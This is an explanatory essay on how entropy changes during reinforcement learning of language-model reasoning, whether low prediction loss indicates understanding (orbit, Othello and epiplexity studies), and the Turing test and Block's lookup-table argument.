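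On this account, entropy falls largely because rewards make answers that were already likely even more likely. The fall is a result of learning, and the formula does not imply that lower entropy itself improves answers.

Training settings can also change entropy. Most of these algorithms use clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in training on math problems, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Two models trained on the same problems with the same rewards could therefore end up with different entropies.

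### Lowering entropy without correct answers

If certainty itself improved performance, training a model to be more certain should improve it even without correct answers to learn from. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, one for mathematics and one for coding, using 60,000 problems without their solutions. One method adjusted the model's parameters directly to lower the entropy of its answers. Another used reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward.

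| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Direct entropy minimisation | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for low token entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

Rewarding low entropy worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Rewarding confidence has also improved Mistral models, so the effect is not limited to the Qwen models used in most of this research.

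The method relies on right answers being more likely than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 lowers the entropy and raises the share of right answers to 69%. On a harder question, the model might be right 30% of the time, give one wrong answer 50% of the time and another 20%. The same procedure lowers the share of right answers to 24%.

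*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a way to train models towards lower semantic entropy. Because a model can earn the reward by settling on a common wrong answer, the method leaves out questions on which the model's answers have very high or very low entropy. Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from lowering entropy on a task that involved reasoning about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

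In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) lowered a model's entropy by training it for ten steps on a single mathematics problem, without using the answer. One of their example problems asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six tests of mathematics, logic and coding rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

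Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and found that changing only the random seed could change a model's average score by as much as a factor of two. They reported peak scores, and chose a training setting partly because its scores varied more, which gave a chance of higher peaks. Their reported gains are therefore closer to the best case than to the likely result of a single attempt. The method also needs some correct answers, because Gao and colleagues chose their training problem by finding one that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

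The gains depended heavily on the starting model.

| Starting model | Average on four mathematics tests before | Peak average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 39.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues also saw smaller gains on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen, and suggest that the Llama model may have started out weaker at mathematics.

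### Lowering entropy without training

Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without changing the model's parameters, which is a cleaner intervention. Their method adjusts the temperature, a setting that divides the token scores going into the softmax function. Lowering it makes the likely tokens even more likely. The method sets the temperature separately at each token, aiming to cut the entropy roughly in half without going below a set minimum.

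| Model | Ordinary sampling | Adjusted temperature | Always the most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 23.1% | 19.6% |

These are averages over five mathematics tests. The third column shows gains over ordinary sampling in this experiment, but always choosing the most probable token, which removes all the randomness, improved scores very little. If less entropy were always better, that method should have done best. Each model answered each question once under each of the three methods, so part of these small differences may be chance.

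A related method changes the token scores themselves until the entropy is low enough. It raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 4.6% to 10.7%. GPT-4o, a leading model from 2024, scored 9.2%. But each main problem is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the model solved only about four more problems than before and one more than GPT-4o. On the test's easier sub-problems, GPT-4o still scored higher, 35.4% to 27.1%.

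### When more certainty starts to hurt

The gains from training towards low entropy often don't last. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen base models on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving them the answers. They rewarded confidence in three ways, and showed mathematically that all three lower policy entropy. Scores generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below where they started. Some runs failed completely, with answers suddenly becoming much shorter. An exception was a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics, which kept improving.

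Zhang and colleagues then found that most of the early gains came from following instructions better, such as giving the final answer in the required form. Reasoning improved only a little, and it got worse after about 20 steps.

They also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a new step in an argument. The next-token distribution tends to have high entropy at these points because the reasoning could continue in several ways. These words became rarer as training lowered the entropy. The scores may have fallen because a model that has stopped writing "wait" has fewer chances to catch a mistake. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that high-entropy parts of an answer tend to be places where a model connects logical steps, checks its work or does something unusual.

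Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from the method, and some got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' lower starting entropy. To test this, they mixed the parameters of base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and trained the mixtures. But the proportion presumably also affects how well a mixture follows instructions, so the experiment can't easily separate the effect of starting entropy from the effect of already being able to follow instructions.

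Gao and colleagues saw a similar decline in the one-shot experiments. Average scores peaked around step 10 and then dropped, although entropy kept falling. They conclude that the method reshapes a model's probabilities and doesn't teach it anything new.

### Holding entropy steady, and raising it

If falling entropy caused the better scores, preventing the fall should prevent the improvement. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the model's entropy before training, then added a bonus for higher entropy whenever it dropped below that level. The bonus grew the longer entropy stayed below the level. Entropy dipped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value.

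Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose anyway. It finished higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. So a model can improve without becoming more certain overall.

Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average test scores during training.

| Test | Correlation with entropy |
|---|---|
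| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +0.05 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +0.09 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +0.42 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 |

Lower entropy was associated with better coding but worse instruction-following, and it had little consistent relation to performance in mathematics, the only subject in the training data. The LiveCodeBench results alone would suggest that certainty and ability are almost the same thing.

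Cui and colleagues' attempts to prevent entropy collapse are also evidence against reading their law as cause and effect. They found that a tiny fraction of tokens caused most of the fall, and developed two methods that restrict training on those tokens. Clip-Cov leaves about two in every 10,000 tokens out of an update, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to a similarly small group. With KL-Cov, entropy was still more than ten times as high as in ordinary training at the point where ordinary training had levelled off. By the original law, the model with higher entropy should have scored lower, but the average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.8% with ordinary GRPO to 52.2% with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 38.6% to 40.6%.

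Other ways of keeping entropy up did not improve performance. When Cui and colleagues added a fixed bonus for entropy, small bonuses did almost nothing, a large one made entropy explode, and a medium one kept entropy stable but didn't improve scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point also kept entropy stable, but made scores worse. Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance.

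*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) confirms this with a wider comparison of training methods. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, against 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov, which is meant to preserve entropy, produced the best average score among the smaller models, but the MATH500 score of its 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. By then the model was writing until it reached the length limit, and the share of its answers in the required box had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reports much better results with Clip-Cov, which kept entropy within a slowly falling range while accuracy on simple questions improved.

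The entropy of a few important tokens may matter more than the average entropy. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (2026) reports that controlling entropy at only about 5% of tokens improved mathematical reasoning, whether the model was rewarded for correct answers or for its own confidence.

Raising entropy can improve scores without any other reward. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, a post from a laboratory at City University of Hong Kong, Wang repeated an earlier experiment by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and rewarding it only for being less certain. Its MATH500 score rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually makes a model collapse, so the gain is temporary, as gains from lowering entropy often are.

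Wang tested the model by always taking its most probable token, so extra randomness during the test can't explain the gain. The training must have changed which tokens were most probable. Gao and colleagues got a similar gain on the same test, 25.8 points compared with Wang's 24.0, by pushing the entropy of a larger model from the same series in the opposite direction.

### Rewards from a coin toss

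Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on random rewards greatly improved the MATH500 scores of Qwen's mathematical models. This result is similarly puzzling because each answer had a 50% chance of being rewarded, whether or not it was correct, so the rewards contained no information about mathematics. Several other families of models did not improve as much.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The upper limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so tokens that are already likely can gain more. With a limit of 20%, one update could raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore strengthen what a model already tends to do. Oertell and colleagues disputed the findings. In their experiments, random rewards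 didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests.

Peter Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, examined the dispute using Qwen, Llama and QwQ models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They proved that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model much directly. Clipping lowered entropy, even though the covariance formula, which leaves out clipping, predicts no change when rewards are random. But lower entropy did not guarantee better scores, and they conclude that it can't explain the gains. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

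### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

Changing entropy has a clearer effect on calibration than on accuracy. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to its right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, it generally gave higher probabilities to the right ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The model was more accurate, but its confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether a particular answer was right.

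Jin and colleagues then trained versions of the model with different bonuses or penalties for entropy. A penalty worsened both the entropy collapse and the overconfidence. A bonus reduced both, and a larger bonus reduced them more. Because the researchers set the bonus themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between finished models would be, though it comes from only one model.

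The order of training matters. Gao and colleagues found that scores fell steadily when they lowered a model's entropy after reinforcement learning, but improved when they lowered entropy first and then applied reinforcement learning. This may be because entropy minimisation depends on right answers being more probable than wrong ones, and reinforcement learning seems to weaken that difference.

### Explaining the gains

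Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models improve when their entropy changes, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Certainty itself makes a model better | Scores rise whenever entropy falls, and fall whenever it rises, whatever the method. |
| The model had seen the test problems in training | Gains appear only in those models and disappear on new problems. |
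| The model learns to present its answers correctly | Gains are large for base models and small for models that already follow instructions. Most come from answers that the marking software previously rejected. |
| The model uses an ability it already had more reliably | Gains come quickly and then stop, and are small where the model was rarely right to begin with. |

The idea that certainty itself improves a model has the least support. Scores rose when Wang raised entropy and when Jin and colleagues held it steady, and they fell when Zhang and colleagues kept lowering it. Entropy still matters in more limited ways. During training, a model that varies its answers has more chances to find one worth rewarding, which is probably why KL-Cov helped. After training, less randomness in how the model writes an answer can prevent occasional mistakes.

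Contaminated tests probably exaggerate some of the gains. Researchers have found signs that Qwen's training data included MATH500 problems, and many of the largest gains are for Qwen models on that test. Direct entropy minimisation also failed to improve the coding model on LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new problems. But contamination can't explain all the gains. Agarwal and colleagues raised the LiveCodeBench score from 18.4% to 24.5% when they used low entropy as a reward. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later paper on the one-problem method, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data cleared of test problems. Lowering its entropy still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding.

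Answer format explains more of the evidence. Gao and colleagues' method added nearly 25 points to the mathematics average of one base model but only 1.4 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that better instruction-following accounted for most of the early improvement in their models. Format could also explain why such different treatments have similar effects. If a base model often rambles or puts its answer in the wrong place, almost any training that disrupts the habit might raise its score. Even the starting scores seem to depend on how researchers run the test. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH500 in Agarwal and colleagues' evaluation and 53.0% in Gao and colleagues' evaluation.

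Still, a model has to be able to solve the problems to get 78.8% on MATH500, however well it presents its answers. Ten training steps on one problem about a sail could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so most of the ability must have been there already. This also fits the small gains on Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, and the lack of any gain where confidence didn't track quality. The best explanation of the large gains is therefore better presentation and more reliable use of existing ability, with some help from contaminated tests. How much each contributed is unclear, because most of these studies don't report how many correct solutions the software rejected before training.

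Reinforcement learning with correct answers may do more than this, and entropy could contribute. One test for new ability is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on single attempts but not on this measure. Cheng and colleagues improved results on this measure, even with very large numbers of attempts, by adding an entropy-based term to the advantage. They designed the term to encourage longer and deeper reasoning rather than uncertainty for its own sake.

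## Can a model predict well without understanding what it predicts?

Loss is better evidence of what a model knows than entropy is, but two systems can predict or compress the same data for very different reasons. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates this with the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets over two decades. Johannes Kepler compressed Brahe's records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating frequent words, but would have learned nothing about planets.

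### Whether understanding is compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) gives a more precise philosophical version of Chaitin's slogan that comprehension is compression. He argues that one person understands a thing better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description in their head. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one line. A logician can rebuild the proof from its main idea and a few rules. Wilkenfeld thinks this ability is understanding itself, not just a result of it.

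Queloz and Beckmann think the two are closely linked but not identical. In their view, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model makes the subject more predictable, and nobody needs to store separately what they can predict. Compression is therefore a by-product, which they call the "representational shadow" of understanding. They say that a model M compresses data D when

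L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data using the model, which equals the model's total surprisal on the data. L(D) is the number needed to describe the data without the model.

Understanding data makes it possible to compress it, provided there is enough of it. Arithmetic coding turns good predictions into short codes, but the model must be described too, and with little data that description can take up more space than the codes save. Kepler's laws, for example, would take up more space than one night's observations.

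The reverse argument, from compression to understanding, fails if we only count bits. Suppose each entry in Brahe's catalogue took 240 bits, 200 for stock wording and 40 for the planet's position. A good shorthand might cut the wording to 10 bits, saving 190 bits per entry. Kepler's laws might cut the position to 15 bits, saving only 25, even though they describe how the planets move and the shorthand doesn't.

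Wilkenfeld has a good answer to this. He counts only information of a kind that is useful in the context, and an astronomer doesn't care about the wording, so the shorthand saves nothing on the 40 bits that matter. Kepler's laws also give positions for dates that Brahe never recorded, so they produce far more useful information from a short description. But this answer requires first deciding what the information should be about, and we can't decide that by counting bits. A defender of Wilkenfeld could reply that every measurement has to be of something, and that choosing what to measure doesn't make the measurement less real.

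Another of Wilkenfeld's examples is harder for his account to handle. Suppose 22 data points follow a simple curve with some random error. A more complicated curve that also fits the errors might take less space to describe than the simple curve plus 22 corrections. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve would then give more understanding of those 22 points, though less of the wider world. Queloz and Beckmann can avoid this odd conclusion because, on their account, someone who fits random errors has mistaken noise for structure.

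The two accounts agree about most cases. The proof the student memorised belonged to a system of logic with only one connecting symbol, ↑, which means "not both". Logicians can define all the usual connectives with it, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Wilkenfeld says most people could use such a system only by brute memorisation. Queloz and Beckmann point out that it shortens the list of symbols but lengthens nearly everything people write with them, so the total length doesn't fall. *Compressing Graphs* takes a middle position, in which the content of understanding is a network of connections that can itself be compressed.

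For a language model, what it has compressed matters more than the disagreement over identity. Queloz and Beckmann accept that even a program that makes .zip files picks up real patterns, such as repeated strings. A language model might pick up patterns in word order, the grammar of English or facts about the world, and each would lower its loss. A model that grasps grammar has a real understanding of the language, but that doesn't give it an understanding of other subjects, such as planets.

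### Testing a model for Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based an experiment on the story of Kepler. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. When it predicted one step ahead in new solar systems, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that assumes planets don't move.

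The researchers then asked whether the model had also learned Newtonian mechanics, which explains why planets follow the orbits that Kepler described. They tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern a learner tends to settle on when a few examples leave many possibilities open. Their "inductive bias probe" has five steps:

1. Choose the facts that determine what happens next, known as the state. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
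2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 such tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Give every copy the same new orbits. If the model relies on the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers, and orbits in different states should usually get different ones.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state directly.

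The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

In a further test, they trained the model to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for a formula that matched the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the oracle supplied the answers, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

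The comparison favours the oracle, which was given the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no model could infer that mass, or the full force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true values of the force from each test orbit, which left distance as the only variable. A model they trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses also failed.

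A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models in 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although any of these models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation. This shows that a system can state a law without recognising when to use it, but it isn't evidence about current models, because much stronger ones have appeared since.

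### Kepler's model or Newton's

A model that fails the probe might still have a sound description of orbits, but one that the researchers didn't test for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the state in advance to use the probe.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the first model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which bins were neighbours, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, they found that it had learned the layout only roughly, with points on a circular orbit scattered over four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

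They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding random noise to the inputs to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use, then checked whether a linear formula could read various quantities from its internal activity. The table gives the approximate share of each quantity's variation that the formula explained.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
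|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.9% |

With 100 positions, the model seemed to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the whole path and continuing it. With only two, it seemed to work like Newton. The reason is clear from a standard approximation for short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path, so it has to calculate the acceleration, which depends on the force.

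This is good evidence that learning to predict can produce an internal model of a subject. It also shows that choosing between models by prediction error can be misleading. The Keplerian model hadn't discovered the deeper law, but it predicted better than the Newtonian one because it used many positions, which made it less sensitive to noise.

However, Liu and colleagues do not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. In their simplified data, every planet orbits the same sun. If the suns had different masses, the model would need at least three positions instead of two to tell how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also looked for quantities inside the model but did not test whether it would use them on a new task, which was the purpose of Vafa and colleagues' probe.

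### What learning to play Othello leaves behind

Vafa and colleagues also tested models that had learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game whose state is the arrangement of pieces. The models almost always predicted legal moves. The probe scored them separately on treating identical boards alike and on telling different boards apart. On both scores, 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained models on three new tasks that depend on the board and compared the results with those of models that had never learned to predict moves.

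| Transformer | Without training on moves | With training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Treats identical boards alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Tells different boards apart | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Says which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Says which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Says whether black has more pieces on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

According to the probe, learning to predict moves did not help the transformer and made it worse at telling boards apart. But the transformer did far better on the new tasks after this training, and the other four types of network in the study also did better on all three tasks. So the models had learned something useful about the board from prediction, and the probe can fail to detect such knowledge. The probe did detect gains in a simpler world, where an agent moves along a line of five positions. In that world, an LSTM, an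 older type of network, improved from 0.46 and 0.72 on the two scores to 0.78 and 0.92.

The Othello transformer was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Another network, trained to draw the board, often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. We should expect this from training on next moves, because a model that knows which moves are legal gains little at that step from knowing the colour of every piece. It can also reread the whole game before each prediction, so it doesn't have to keep an exact board in memory.

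### Whether language models compress concepts too much

The word "bird" groups thousands of species under one label and leaves out the differences between them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models trade detail for simplicity in the same way as people. They compared the internal representations of words in more than 40 models with ratings from psychology experiments of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

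The models' groupings matched the human categories fairly well, usually scoring about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at reflecting how typical an item is of its category. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most of the models that generate text, the similarity between an item's representation and its category's had a correlation of less than 0.15 with human ratings. BERT, a much smaller and older model designed to represent text, reached 0.38.

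Shani and colleagues then gave each way of grouping the items a score, with lower being better:

score = bits of information about an item that its group provides + average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

Eight items in two groups of four score 1 on the first part, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. The same items in eight groups of one score 3 on the first part and 0 on the second. The models' own groupings always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because those categories help them reason flexibly.

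The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The paper found the model's groupings with k-means, an algorithm designed to minimise the average squared distance from the centre of each group, which is exactly the second part of the score. It also measured those distances in the model's own representation, not in anything taken from people's minds, so human categories could hardly have scored better. The poor match on typicality is more interesting, but it comes from distances between representations, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

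This kind of compression also discards information, while loss measures lossless compression. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their score and results on the multiple-choice test MMLU (r = −0.20). Grouping words efficiently, at least, does not seem to make a model more capable.

### Equal entropy, unequal lessons

Loss measures how many bits a model still needs for the data after learning. It doesn't measure how much the model had to learn to get there. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a separate measure for that. They start from the same two-part sum that Queloz and Beckmann use, but allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that makes this total as small as possible:

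length of P + average surprisal of the data under P

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The average surprisal under P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Photographs of animals have high epiplexity because a model can learn about shapes, fur and legs from them. Shuffling the pixels makes the photographs hard to predict and leaves a model almost nothing to learn. A model can also learn more from code that carries out an algorithm than from a file of randomly generated passwords.

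Two files can even have the same entropy and the same length but teach very different amounts. Imagine that every line of both files begins with two random three-digit numbers. In File A, six zeros always follow. In File B, the product of the two numbers follows, written with six digits:

| File A | File B |
|---|---|
| 347 585 000000 | 347 585 202995 |
| 120 416 000000 | 120 416 049920 |

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so the two random numbers on each line carry 2 × log₂ 900 ≈ 19.6 bits of information. The last six digits add no information in either file because they follow from what came before, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss on both files. But a model has to learn to multiply to reach that loss on File B, while on File A it only has to learn to write zeros.

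File B also shows why the amount of data matters. A model that treated the product as six random digits would need about 20 bits to encode it in each line. If a multiplication routine took 1,000 bits to describe, including it would shorten the total description only after about 50 lines. The shortest description of a ten-line file would leave it out.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how loss falls during training. In the simplest version, they add up how far the loss is above its final value at each step. On File A, the loss would soon settle near 19.6 bits per line. On File B, it would stay well above that until the model had learned to multiply, so the total would be larger.

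The time limit matters because data can look random to one observer and not to another. Digits that a secure program generates from a short seed look like coin tosses to any efficient predictor without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although their Shannon entropy is no more than the length of the seed. A model would have a high loss on these data and learn almost nothing from them.

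They report that epiplexity correlates with performance on unfamiliar tasks and helps explain why training on text is useful for more tasks than training on images. But they warn that it doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. It measures how much structure there is to learn, regardless of what that structure is about. If the stenographer's shorthand had complicated rules, those rules would add to the catalogue's epiplexity without making it more informative about planets.

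### What to add to a low loss

Anyone inferring understanding from a low loss should first say what the model is supposed to understand, then measure the loss on the tokens that depend on it. In Brahe's catalogue, those tokens are the positions, not the stock wording. The stenographer would fail this test, but the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained would pass, because it predicted positions almost perfectly.

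The model also has to succeed where a likely shortcut would fail. Suppose a spacecraft in orbit briefly fires its engine and moves onto a different ellipse. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will make wrong predictions for a while, but a model that calculates the force from the last two positions should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned the underlying law would handle unfamiliar cases better, but they did not run a test of this kind.

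It should then learn related tasks from fewer examples, or do better on them, than a similar model without the original training. The Othello models passed this test for simple facts about the board. A researcher who finds a quantity such as force inside a model should also change that quantity and check that the predictions change correctly, because the model may contain the information without using it.

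Queloz and Beckmann give a similar list of signs people use to judge whether someone understands something: clear explanations, accurate predictions, success on hard problems, good answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. These signs work because people find it hard to produce them all without understanding. Explanation is weaker evidence in a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of explanations of gravity. Patterned errors are stronger evidence. A model that always left out the pull of small moons would be using a simplified theory, whereas one whose predictions implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems would not seem to have a theory.

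A model's understanding need not be simple. Queloz and Beckmann think people prefer short, elegant theories partly because they have to teach theories to others and earn one another's trust. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which lets it predict well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. If they are right, failing to find a simple formula inside a model is weaker evidence that it lacks understanding than seeing it fail on new cases.

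## Can a system behave intelligently without being intelligent?

A sceptic can accept that a system explains things clearly, predicts accurately and solves new problems, and still ask whether something with no intelligence could do the same. If it could, no test of behaviour would be conclusive, whether it used conversation, benchmark problems or cross-entropy loss.

### What Turing proposed

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that studying how people use the word "think" would reduce the question to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In a 1952 BBC broadcast he described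 a simpler version, in which a jury judges many times whether it is questioning a person or a machine pretending to be one.

People often credit Turing with claims he didn't make. He did not say that thinking means passing the test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes him saying in a broadcast that whether a machine can pass is not the same question as whether it can think, though "near enough for our present purposes". He also did not treat failure as proof that a machine can't think, since a machine might think very differently from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, but he did not set this as the standard for passing.

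Turing also considered whether a machine might just be repeating things. He noted that examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The student replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the student answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that a machine able to keep giving answers like these would be much more than a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

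*Turing's Brainchild* compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went in. But the test still depends on human judges, who can be easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

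### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses the story of ELIZA to show why intelligence can't depend on what a judge believes. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first repairs the Turing test as well as he can. He assumes that we can identify sensible replies without a judge, and defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the other person might say. A paralysed person and a clever person pretending to be stupid both have this capacity.

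He then argues that even the repaired definition fails:

1. People can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team with enough time could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
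3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and continues in the same way.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
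5. But it isn't intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Block supports this step with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other one. His play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it. Similarly, if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

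Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so human authorship isn't the real problem. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which he admits he can't define. He doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent just because their minds turned out to be very different from ours.

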